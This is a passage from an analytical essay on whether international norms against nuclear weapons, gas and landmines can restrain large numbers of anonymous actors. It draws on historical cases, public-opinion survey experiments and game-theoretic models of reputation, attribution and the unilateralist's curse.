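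Fear of retaliation cannot explain why the United States refrained from using nuclear weapons in the early years. For roughly a decade after 1945 it had either a nuclear monopoly or an overwhelming lead, and it fought a bloody and frustrating war in Korea without using the bomb. President Truman came to abhor the weapon after Hiroshima, but his successor, Eisenhower, did not. On seven occasions in the spring of 1953, Eisenhower's National Security Council discussed using it. Eisenhower called nuclear weapons "simply another weapon in our arsenal". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to break down what he considered a false distinction between them and other arms, but he admitted at a March meeting that, given world opinion, "we could not use an A-bomb".

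This is strong evidence because Eisenhower and Dulles had no reason to invent the taboo. They disliked it, wanted to destroy it, and were talking to their own advisers. But the evidence doesn't show that the taboo would have held, because in May the council approved a contingency plan that included atomic attacks on China, and the war ended after China accepted terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald argues that the taboo prevented a casual resort to the bomb and gained time.

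Vietnam is the hardest test of her argument. The United States lost to a small non-nuclear enemy even though it had plenty of warheads and suitable targets such as ports, bridges and railways. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had mattered very little. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first, although official policy threatened first use. A 1967 White House memo listed the use of low-yield weapons to devastate part of North Vietnam and called it "virtually unthinkable".

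Officials also worried that a nuclear strike might bring China into the war, which is an ordinary strategic reason for restraint. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff rated that danger much lower than civilian officials did. Tannenwald argues that moral and political objections carried more weight because the experts disagreed about the risk.

Richard Nixon had no such scruples. In 1969 his staff prepared Operation Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on mountain passes. Nixon cancelled it after huge anti-war protests that October. Tannenwald sees little reason to think he would have refrained from using small nuclear weapons if he could have done so in secret, the way he bombed Cambodia. This is a guess about a man who exaggerated his toughness, and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, denied that the government had ever considered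 nuclear use in a concrete crisis. But if the guess is right, it supports the sceptic's case. The taboo would then have restrained Nixon because other people held it and would have known what he had done.

McNamara thus fits one half of the premise because he had internalised the norm, and Nixon fits the other because he expected to suffer consequences for breaking it.

A critic can accept these episodes and still doubt that a moral belief is needed to explain them. Rationalists, as Tannenwald summarised their position in a later article, would say that nuclear weapons are uniquely destructive and impossible to defend against, so a convention against using them is obviously sensible. But we might expect a purely practical convention to treat small and large explosions differently. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, described to State Department planners hypothetical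 weapons in which a nuclear explosion would drive metal projectiles, with only conventional effects on the target. The planners unanimously opposed the weapons, and objected even to a version in which the explosion would take place in the United States.

Cohen's story shows that officials cared more about the category than the damage, but self-interest could produce the same attitude. Complete bans have held better in wartime than partial ones, so a planner who feared nuclear war might refuse every exception for that reason alone.

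Tannenwald's argument is harder to test in the Gulf War of 1991. President Bush decided beforehand not to answer Iraqi chemical weapons with nuclear or chemical ones, and the war plans contained no nuclear options. The obvious explanation is that the coalition could win without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald replies that the United States had good conventional alternatives partly because it had long regarded nuclear weapons as a last resort. She may be right, but nearly any practical reason for restraint can be traced to an earlier norm in this way, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against such a claim. Korea and Vietnam support her case better, because in those wars officials complained about the taboo or followed it to some disadvantage.

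### Gas in the Pacific

The norm against gas is older and owes much to accident. According to Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence*, it began with a declaration at The Hague in 1899 against asphyxiating shells, which delegates accepted largely because no such shell existed and the ban seemed unimportant. After the First World War, the chemical industry and gas-warfare lobbies in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and preserve chemical warfare departments. The public alarm they caused put governments under pressure to prohibit it. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state pushed through a complete ban, although a subcommittee of experts had unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

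American forces did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of Pacific islands during the Second World War. Price and Tannenwald think gas would have been enormously effective there, and Japan posed no threat of retaliation in kind. Washington may have worried that using gas in the Pacific would lead to its use in Europe, but that reason disappeared when Germany surrendered in May 1945, three months before Japan did. General mercy does not explain the restraint either, since the firebombing of Tokyo that spring caused more destruction than the atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

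Historians usually say the powers avoided gas in the Second World War because each side had warned the other, governments and the public abhorred it, and armies were unprepared to use it. Lamberth and Scharre offer another reason, that gas has little military value. Price and Tannenwald, however, argue that military staffs often judged gas useful and that experts never settled the dispute over its usefulness. They also attribute the lack of preparation partly to the norm, because legal and moral opposition had kept armies from adopting gas as a standard weapon.

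Their answer on military value shows only that opinions differed. The norm probably mattered most where the value of gas was in doubt, because it gave officials who disliked gas a reason to refuse and made those who favored gas argue for an exception.

Violators' excuses also changed. In the First World War, Germany openly defended gas as no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. When Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36, it argued instead that Ethiopia was unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. Iraq denied using gas against Iran until the last year of their war in the 1980s, then pleaded self-defence while endorsing the general prohibition. By then violators no longer disputed that gas was wrong. The Italian excuse also shows how a norm can leave people out, because this one protected mainly those whom the violator recognised as members of the same society.

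### What the public would approve

Tannenwald studied records of what a few dozen officials said and did. Later researchers ran survey experiments on ordinary citizens, giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a story to read and comparing their answers.

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. Support rose sharply when the scenario gave nuclear weapons an advantage over conventional ones in destroying an important target. Those opposed seemed to worry mainly that nuclear use might set a precedent and lead other states to use such weapons against the United States or its allies.

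Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, then recreated the choice the United States faced in 1945 in an imaginary war with Iran. The United States could launch a ground attack that would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or it could drop an atomic bomb on Iranian civilians. Sagan said in a talk that 60 per cent of respondents approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and almost 60 per cent still approved if it would kill two million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). Approval of the real bombings had fallen from 85 per cent just after the war to 45 per cent in 2015, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. The experiment suggests that many people who regret Hiroshima would accept something similar if American lives were at stake now.

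The result extends beyond Americans judging their own government. Schwartz (2024) examined the assumption, made in a famous American policy paper of 1950, that foreigners would condemn an American nuclear attack more readily than Americans would. Experiments in the United States and India varied which country used the weapon. Lawfare reports that between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents supported nuclear use, and that support was no lower when an allied or partner country carried out the attack. None of the imaginary targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to fear nuclear retaliation.

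Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that invented scenarios lack real political stakes, and built their own experiment around Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. The objection has some force, because in a real crisis people would hear from allies, generals and opponents of the strike. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* notes that attitudes can shift with the arguments people encounter in the press. *Nuclear Shibboleths* criticizes the habit of sorting every motive into "rationalist" or "normative". Fear of setting a precedent fits neither category neatly, because it is a calculation about consequences that assumes other governments are watching to see what has become acceptable.

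These findings seem at odds with the fear of public outrage in Tannenwald's records. Leaders may have listened less to the average citizen than to protesters and allied governments, who had stronger views and more ways to cause trouble. Whatever the reason, if most citizens have little aversion to nuclear weapons as such, much of the taboo's strength must lie in governments and armed forces. Private individuals who gained a comparable capability would not automatically share the taboo.

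The respondents were judging a government's decision in a war, mostly with their own soldiers' lives at stake. Someone can approve of such a decision without ever wishing to kill anyone, so the answers don't show that these people are ready to commit mass murder. The ordinary prohibition on murder still applies to them. The surveys cast doubt on an additional inhibition against using a particular weapon, which might hold back a person who had already decided that violence was justified. Fear of setting a precedent would also do little to restrain such a person, unless imitators might harm their country or cause.

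### How a state's norm reaches individuals

A treaty binds governments, but the acts it forbids are carried out by people. Governments reach those people most directly through law. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the landmine treaty both require members to make the forbidden acts crimes for people under their jurisdiction. Armed forces also teach soldiers the laws of war, as the Geneva Conventions require, and commanders can lock up weapons and discipline soldiers. People in a profession or ministry have a further reason to comply because they depend on the good opinion of their colleagues.

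Tannenwald's cases illustrate some of these channels. Truman's distaste for nuclear weapons slowed planning for their use on the battlefield, so virtually no American or allied troops had trained for such use when the Korean War began. Career risk contributed to restraint in Vietnam. Cohen recalled that anyone in the Pentagon "caught thinking seriously" of using nuclear weapons there would soon be in trouble. When General Westmoreland set up a secret group in 1968 to study nuclear options for relieving the besieged base at Khe Sanh, Washington shut it down for fear of a leak.

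Even a president needs other people's help. Nixon hid Duck Hook from his secretaries of state and defence, who urged him not to go ahead once they learned of it. Two scientists the planners consulted about nuclear targets objected on military and moral grounds.

The second premise is incomplete. A norm can restrain even a commander who neither believes in it nor fears punishment, if people who did believe in it never wrote the plans or trained the crews needed to break it. Price and Tannenwald give the same kind of account of gas in the Second World War.

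Someone who acts alone faces almost none of the checks found in an organization. Nobody has to approve the plan, and no colleague can refuse to help or warn a newspaper. Even a group of five has some of these checks, because any member may object or inform on the others. A lone actor is still subject to criminal law, but the police have to find them first.

Professional training is probably the most likely way for a sense of a norm's legitimacy to spread outside government. A microbiologist who spends years in laboratories learns how to grow a culture and also what colleagues find abhorrent, and may keep that attitude after leaving. This works only while people have to learn the skill from the profession, because someone who downloads a finished tool gets the capability without the training.

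### Syria and the reply from condemnation

If states uphold norms for everyone else, it matters whether their own commitment is weakening. Richard Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argued that the first large-scale chemical attack in twenty-five years, during Syria's civil war, had in effect reinforced the taboo on chemical weapons, even though the gas attacks there looked like a sign of erosion. Both sides denied responsibility, which implied that no government could admit to such an attack and keep its standing. Governments, the press and the public reacted with outrage, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. BackStory's *Rules of Engagement* suggests that Iraq's denials in the 1980s had a similar effect, helping to mark gas as aberrant even while Iraq was using it.

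This reply is right about what a norm is, since a breach gives people an occasion to show their disapproval. But Price was writing in October 2013, and the attacks did not stop. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the United Nations and the chemical weapons watchdog held the Syrian government responsible, and it denied the charge again. The government evidently still thought an admission would hurt it, yet it used gas when it expected a denial to limit the damage. A norm confirmed in this way can survive as a standard for judging conduct while failing to protect people, and where a single breach is enough for disaster, the disapproval comes only after the harm is done.

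### Leaving the landmine treaty

The landmine case tests the reply differently, because the states concerned did not hide or deny anything. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines under any circumstances. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left it in December 2025. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February, according to Brussels Signal (2025). *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls these the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

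The reason for leaving the Ottawa Convention was Russia, which never joined it. The Baltic and Polish defence ministers said in March 2025 that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" to defend NATO's eastern flank, according to JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025). Finland's defence minister told Reuters that Finland had studied Russia's use of massed infantry in Ukraine and that this was an argument for mines, as quoted in South Asia Times' *Poland and Baltic States to Dump Landmines Treaty Citing Russian Threat*.

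On this account the norm gave way when the weapon's military value seemed to rise, as Lamberth and Scharre would expect. A commentary on ReliefWeb disputes that value and describes the exits mainly as a display of resolve that could harm the countries' own citizens more than an invader. Several of the states had also joined late: Estonia in 2004, Latvia in 2005 and Finland in 2012 (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, 2026). Perhaps the norm never became a habit there, although twenty years of membership should have given it a fair chance.

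In July 2025 Ukraine, a member at war, announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension and does not let a country withdraw during an armed conflict. Like Iraq when it pleaded self-defence, Ukraine claimed an exception without challenging the general rule. The other members rejected the claim.

The remaining members were gentler with the five states that left the treaty. Their joint report in December 2025 expressed "regret", some delegations acknowledged the departing states' security concerns, and New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, complained that the text was too weak. Price's reply depends on general condemnation, which was muted here. The five states left lawfully and gave their reasons publicly, and Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to produce mines again. Their exits are better evidence that the norm is eroding than a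 hidden breach would be, because these governments no longer accepted that the rule should bind them.

The norm has weakened outside the treaty too. The United States never joined, but Abramson notes that for decades it made no new mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It then supplied them to Ukraine in 2024. In December 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that removes geographic limits on their use. Earlier American governments had felt obliged to justify an exception for Korea, but the new policy no longer treats it as one.

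Most members of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention have stayed. Lebanon joined in May 2026, bringing the total to 162, and the treaty's president took this as proof that the stigma against mines endures, according to the convention's *Lebanon Joins Global Anti-Landmine Treaty, Reinforcing International Norm in Challenging Times* (2026). She has an interest in that reading, but harm from mines is cumulative, and members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Non-compliance also does great harm. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, ten per cent more than the year before.

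In all these disputes, critics knew whom to address. The treaty's members could tell Ukraine that its suspension was invalid, and Syria had to answer an accusation. When nobody knows who carried out an attack, people can still condemn it and remind one another of the rule, but the attacker doesn't need to deny it or offer an excuse.

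## What large numbers and anonymity do to restraint

An attacker whom nobody can identify today may still worry about being identified later. The sceptic's third premise, that anonymous actors seldom face consequences for a breach, does not specify how often they would have to face them before a breach stopped being worthwhile. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can provide an answer for simple cases. The fourth and fifth premises, that a large population will contain some people whom the norm has not reached and that one breach may be enough, also require some elementary probability.

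### Two parties who meet again

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles with this structure in 1950 at RAND, which was studying game theory for its possible applications to nuclear strategy.

Two parties each decide whether to keep a limit or break it. If both keep it, each gets 3 points. If both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, the violator gets 5 and the other gets 0. Breaking the limit earns a party more points whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 if the other keeps it, 1 instead of 0 if the other breaks it), so two selfish parties who meet once will both break it and get 1 point each instead of 3.

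Parties that keep meeting have more to consider. Let d, the discount factor, be the value today of a point due in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and is low for a party that is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon. Suppose each side keeps the limit until the other breaks it, and from then on breaks it in every round. A party that always complies receives R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A party that cheats receives T once and P ever after, which is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good when

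d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

which is 2/4, or 0.5, with these payoffs. This is the reciprocity that Morrow found between states at war. *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) used a computer tournament to show how it can get started among players who don't cooperate at first, and how it can resist invasion by other strategies once it is established.

The threshold of 0.5 assumes that the victim always knows who cheated. Now suppose the breach is secret, and let q be the chance in each round that the victim traces it. Until that happens, the victim goes on complying. If V is the value of cheating in every round, then

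V = T + d[qP/(1 − d) + (1 − q)V],

because after collecting T the cheat either faces punishment for good, with probability q, or is back in the same position as before. Complying is at least as good when R/(1 − d) ≥ V, and solving for q gives

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / [d(R − P)].

For d = 0.9, the required chance is 0.2/1.8, or about 11 per cent. The required chance is the same for a party that plans to cheat once and then behave.

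A patient party can therefore do better by complying even if it expects to get away with eight breaches out of nine. The third premise is weaker than it sounds, because "seldom" may be often enough. But the chance of exposure needed depends heavily on d. It is 1 per cent for a party with d = 0.99 and 67 per cent for one with d = 0.6. Below 0.5, even certain exposure is not enough.

The required q also depends on R − P, which is how much the victim can take away each round by ending its own restraint. A government that trades and negotiates with its victim has a lot to lose if the victim does this. A private person usually gains little from the victim's restraint, so R − P is close to zero and the required q rises above 1, which is impossible.

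An actor who strikes once and disappears has no later rounds, so d = 0 and losing the victim's cooperation makes no difference. The choice is between 5 points for cheating and 3 for restraint, and only a penalty from outside the game, such as prison, can deter the actor. A penalty of F points is enough when qF ≥ T − R. With a 5 per cent chance of arrest, F must be at least 40 points, twenty times the gain from cheating. Courts can often impose penalties that large on a thief or an extortionist. But for somebody who expects to die in the attack, or does not mind prison, F is close to zero and better attribution does not help.

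### Punishment among strangers

In a larger group, members other than the victim can punish a violation. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), the economist Michihiro Kandori examined whether a community could restrain its members even if nobody knew whom they were dealing with. In his model, N players form random pairs each round and play the prisoner's dilemma. Players see what their current partner does but not who the partner is, and they learn nothing about the other pairs.

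Kandori proposed a punishment that spreads from player to player. Everyone cooperates at first. Anyone who defects or meets a defector then defects against everyone they meet. Their partners do the same, until the whole community has stopped cooperating. A player who cares enough about the future won't defect first, because that would start this collapse.

Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, gives the exact conditions, which are easiest to state with two ratios. The gain from cheating a cooperator is g = (T − R)/(R − P), and the loss from cooperating with a cheater is l = (P − S)/(R − P). In the example above, g = 1 and l = 0.5. For any g, l and N, nobody gains by cheating first if d is close enough to 1 and the others follow the strategy.

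However, players must also be willing to carry out the punishment. Someone who meets the first defector may prefer to keep cooperating, because this slows the collapse of cooperation. Kandori's theorem deals with this problem only if the loss from cooperating with a defector is large enough, given the gain from defecting and the size of the community, to make players punish. As the community grows, the necessary loss becomes implausibly large.

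Glenn Ellison removed this condition in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) by making the punishment milder. After each round, a random public signal may trigger an amnesty, after which all players cooperate again. If an amnesty is likely to end the collapse soon anyway, players have less reason to slow it by cooperating with defectors, so they are willing to join in the punishment. With the right chance of amnesty, cooperation is possible for every g, l and N if d is high enough. Ellison then showed that sufficiently patient players can cooperate without the signal. With amnesties, cooperation also survives rare accidental defections.

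The patience required grows slowly with the size of the group. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, explains that the number of defectors grows exponentially until they make up a substantial part of the population. It can at most double in each round, so it takes about twenty rounds to go from one defector to a million. As a rough calculation, suppose a cheat can exploit others for k rounds before the whole community turns. The condition for two parties then becomes

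d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With k = 20 and the same payoffs, d must be at least about 0.97, compared with 0.5 for a single partner. That is high, but not unrealistic for people who deal with one another every day. So neither large numbers nor anonymity rules out restraint in principle, even among selfish people.

The scheme depends on everyone responding to incentives. Ellison pointed out that it would fail if even one player were "crazy" and always defected. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that no other scheme can solve this problem in a large anonymous group. If each player has a small, fixed and independent chance of being someone who always defects, then as the group grows, the average payoff falls towards what everyone would get if nobody cooperated, however patient the other players are. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies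 in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

The proof compares a group containing n players who always defect with a group containing n + 1. If a normal player in the first group starts to imitate the defectors, the group looks exactly like the second to everyone else. In a large group where nobody knows how many players always defect, n and n + 1 are almost equally likely, so the extra defector hardly changes how the others behave. The imitator therefore loses almost nothing by defecting, and the same is true of every other normal player.

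This strengthens the sceptic's fourth premise. A few people whom the norm has not reached do harm directly, and they can also remove everyone else's selfish reason to comply. But the players in these models have no conscience, so the theorem does not apply to communities where most people have internalised the norm.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020) describes two ways selfish players can sustain cooperation. They can keep to smaller groups. If one person in a hundred always defects, the best size is on the order of a hundred people. Or they can recognise one another and share blacklists of known cheats before each encounter, which makes cooperation possible even in very large groups. Recognition alone is not enough, because learning about everyone from personal experience takes too long.

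Beraldo and Sugden (2015) found that some cooperation can survive among anonymous people if they are free not to take part and if they sometimes gain more by cooperating than by cheating. The option of staying out, as when a trader refuses a deal with a stranger, keeps the number of cheats down. A hospital whose network is attacked does not have that option.

All of these schemes also respond only after a defection, so against a single catastrophic breach they can work only by deterrence.

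### Names that people can throw away

Kandori's paper also shows, more hopefully, that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if every member carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, that changes with their conduct according to fixed rules. A pseudonym can serve as such a label only if its owner cannot simply replace it.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model what happens when people can change their names for free. In each round, a fraction of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point and mutual defection earns 0, while a player who cheats a cooperator gains 2 and the victim loses 1. Everyone can look up the full history of any name. If names are permanent, defecting against a cheat for one round is enough to deter cheating, but if names are free, the cheat can avoid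 this punishment by returning as a newcomer under a new name.

The community can respond by requiring newcomers to cooperate with established members, who sometimes defect against them. Members then prefer to keep their old names, since taking a new one would mean being treated as a newcomer again. The average payoff per round is about 1 − c/(2 − c), where c is the share of players who leave each round. If a tenth leave, the payoff is roughly 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does noticeably better in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes. They argue that the same is true if a few players are malicious.

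An online marketplace can tolerate a loss of 5 per cent, though honest newcomers bear most of it. Friedman and Resnick also considered entry fees, but a fee high enough to restrain rich members would keep poor ones out. They preferred pseudonyms limited to one per person in each community. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity and certifies the pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic technique called a blind signature. Other members never learn who the person is, but anyone who ruins their pseudonym's reputation cannot get another.

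The third premise therefore applies less to people who keep a lasting name and need to be trusted again. Lasting names do little to restrain someone who builds a good record in order to do harm once. A community can also take away only what it controls, so a forum can expel a member but cannot remove a program the member has already downloaded.

### One victim and several suspects

A victim often has a list of suspects and some evidence, but no proof. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this with one defender and n potential attackers, at most one of whom gets the chance to attack. Attacker i gains x_i from an attack and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against him. He therefore attacks only if x_i exceeds the amount by which attacking raises his chance of suffering retaliation.

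The defender's evidence may suggest an attack when there was none (a false alarm), fail to reveal a real one (a detection failure), or point to the wrong attacker (misidentification). Retaliating against attacker i is worth y_i to the defender if i is guilty and y_i − 1 if i is innocent, where y_i lies between 0 and 1. The defender therefore retaliates when the probability that i is guilty, given the evidence, is above 1 − y_i. If y_i is 0.3, for example, the defender must be more than 70 per cent sure.

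Suppose a defender has two suspects, A and B, and there are no false alarms. Evidence pointing to B turns up after 60 per cent of B's attacks, but also after 20 per cent of A's. If both attack equally often, the probability that B is guilty given such evidence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent, and the defender retaliates. If A begins to attack three times as often, the probability falls to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.6), or 50 per cent. The defender no longer retaliates against B, so B can attack with less fear, although B's conduct and the quality of the evidence are unchanged.

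Baliga and his co-authors proved that in their model, whenever one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others attack at least as often as before, because suspicion falls more heavily on that attacker. Conversely, if a norm or an agreement restrains the most aggressive attacker in the model, the others come under more suspicion. Restraint by one well-known government could then reduce attacks by actors who never accepted the norm, as long as they fear retaliation.

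Baliga and colleagues found that better attribution usually strengthens deterrence, but that two kinds of improvement can weaken it. In their model, deterrence improves when the defender has fewer false alarms, or detects more attacks without becoming worse at identifying the attackers. It also improves when the defender misses an attack that it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong party.

Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the attackers are hard to identify. In an invented example, Iran has two possible attackers, Israel, which attacks on 80 per cent of its opportunities, and Saudi Arabia, which attacks on 50 per cent. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but mistakes a third of them for Saudi ones. It can no longer trust evidence against Saudi Arabia and stops acting on it, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. This makes the evidence against Israel less reliable too.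 In the end Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack whenever they can.

The pursuit of certainty can also weaken deterrence. In one example, a single suspect's attacks produce suspicious traffic three times out of four, and the same traffic appears by accident one time in four when there is no attack. With the payoffs that Baliga and colleagues chose, the suspect attacks on a quarter of its opportunities. The defender then discovers a piece of code that proves the suspect's guilt but turns up in only a quarter of its attacks. When the code is missing, the defender has more reason to suspect a false alarm and retaliates less often. The suspect then attacks on a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

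In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga advises leaders to respond very aggressively when the evidence meets their standard of proof, but suggests they might hold back "when there's a lot of noise", because others can exploit a policy of automatic retaliation. A norm of punishing every attack could therefore do harm if it led governments to act on poor evidence.

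The model applies best to a short list of suspects who all have something to lose. A long list makes attribution much harder. If ten suspects are equally likely to be guilty at first, a defender who wants to be 90 per cent sure of one needs evidence that fits that suspect 81 times better than each of the others. With a million suspects, the figure rises to about nine million. A seized computer or a confession may be that strong, but vague clues such as the language of the code or the attacker's working hours are not.

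### The chance of at least one breach

So far the question has been whether a given actor will hold back. For the single-breach harms of the fifth premise, what counts is the chance that everybody does. Let N be the number of actors able to cause the disaster, and p the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one breach is

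1 − (1 − p)^N.

The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates of any real danger.

| Number of actors (N) | Yearly chance for each (p) | Expected breaches per year (Np) | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

Each person in the second row is a thousand times less likely to cause a disaster than each state in the first, but the million people together are far more likely to cause one than the ten states. A norm or some other measure would have to reduce p to about one in a hundred million to bring the group's risk down to that of the states. Even a norm that dissuaded nine in ten of the people who would otherwise commit the act would leave a yearly risk of about 10 per cent.

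Having few actors does not guarantee safety either, because the risk builds up over time. If ten states each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaching a norm every year, the chance of at least one breach in a century would be 63 per cent. The chance would be the same in a single year for a million people who each had a one-in-a-million chance of breaching it that year.

Breaches are often linked, although the formula treats them as independent. A war, an ideology or a leaked tool can push many people to act at once. Suppose the million people belong to groups of a hundred whose members all act together or not at all, and each person's chance, p, is still one in a million. There are then only 10,000 separate chances of a breach, and the yearly risk of at least one falls from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent, but any breach brings a hundred at once. If instead one attack inspires imitators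 who would otherwise have done nothing, p itself rises.

Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody would commit the act and an even chance that p is two in a million. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one breach in the coming year is 43 per cent instead of 63. Calculating the risk from the average p can therefore overstate it.

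People also differ in how capable and dangerous they are. If they act independently and each has only a small chance of doing it, the total risk depends almost entirely on the sum of those chances. If 999,000 of the million could never do it and the remaining thousand each had a chance of one in a thousand, the total risk would still be 63 per cent. But it would be much easier to reduce, because police, employers and suppliers would have only a thousand people to watch, provided they could identify them.

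The same person must also have both the capability and the intent. Suppose one person in a million would commit the act each year if able to, and one person in a thousand is able to. If capability and intent are unrelated, the yearly risk for a population of a million is only about 0.1 per cent. If a new tool then makes everyone able to do it, the risk rises to 63 per cent without any change in intent. In practice, capability and intent are probably related. Professional training may reduce the wish to misuse a skill, but people who want to do harm also seek the means.

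These corrections can change the answer by a factor of several hundred, so multiplying the world's population by a guessed fraction of madmen does not give a very reliable estimate. But they do not refute the sceptic's main point, and each advance that makes the act easier increases the number of people a norm would have to restrain.

### People who mean well

People with good intentions can cause a disaster, just as selfish or malicious people can. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers several people who can each take a step that affects everyone, and who all care only about the common good. If each acts on personal judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best for the group, because the decision effectively falls to whoever is most optimistic about it, and that person is especially likely to be mistaken.

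Suppose that publishing a dangerous discovery would do more harm than good, and that each scientist who knows about it has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging this and therefore publishing it. The chance of publication is 41 per cent with five scientists (1 − 0.9^5) and 88 per cent with twenty. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less.

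Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* gives as examples leaks of information about weapons technologies, the introduction of rabbits to Australia, and a possible decision by one country to cool the climate by geoengineering. The curse is a problem for the sceptic's opponents because someone who has internalised a norm can still breach it by mistake. A person may sincerely believe that nobody should endanger the public, and still release something dangerous after wrongly concluding it is safe.

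Yet a norm may help more here than anywhere else. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. They could instead talk to the others first, hold a vote, or defer to what most of them think. Well-meaning people have a reason to follow such a norm even if nobody could trace the act to them or punish them for it, because others' restraint is evidence that the act is a bad idea. But each person has to know that others are facing the same choice.

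*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to people using the idea to stop others from acting. Deference does prevent some beneficial actions. If five people must all agree before anyone takes a beneficial step, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging it, they will block it 41 per cent of the time. That is too much caution for most decisions, since people can undo a mistake or learn from it. The case for deference is strongest where the harm would be severe and irreversible, which is the kind of harm the fifth premise is about.

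### When the damage adds up

When harm is cumulative and each breach does damage h, the expected damage in a year is Nph, which falls in direct proportion to p.

Anonymity still makes restraint hard to enforce. When nobody can see who contributed to the total, a community may try to punish everyone whenever the total is too high. Wolitzky explains that this fails in large groups because random variation hides any one person's contribution, so nearly everyone has a reason to leave restraint to others. Collective punishment gives people an incentive to comply only if they are almost infinitely patient.

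Checking individuals at random works much better. If inspectors examine one person in ten and fine violators more than ten times what they gained, an ordinary selfish person can expect to lose more than they gain by breaking the rule. The inspectors do not need to know in advance who is likely to cheat, but they must be able to find the people they select and collect the fine. People they cannot reach, and people who don't care about money, will still do damage, but each will do only their own share.

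Suppose a million people each have a one in 100,000 chance of breaking a rule in a given year, for an average of ten breaches a year. If the harm adds up with each breach, a norm that halves each person's chance also halves the expected damage. But if a single breach is enough for disaster, the same norm lowers the yearly chance of disaster from 99.995 per cent to 99.3 per cent.

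## How earlier bans on private conduct fared: piracy, slavery, drugs and landmines

Piracy was once a common occupation at sea and is now a rare crime, although pirates signed no treaties and governments did not know most of their names. The Atlantic slave trade, also largely in private hands, ended altogether. These cases are the best historical reply to sceptics who doubt that norms can restrain many anonymous actors, because in both cases large numbers of private people stopped doing something an international norm forbade. Sceptics can respond by pointing to illegal drugs, which nearly every government prohibits and more than 300 million people use.

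### Nadelmann's five stages

In *Global prohibition regimes* (1990), the political scientist Ethan Nadelmann compared bans on piracy, slavery and drugs with bans on counterfeiting, aircraft hijacking and the killing of endangered animals. A global prohibition regime forbids an activity to both governments and private people, under international law and each state's criminal law. Unlike most arms control treaties, these regimes target individuals such as smugglers and pirates from the start.

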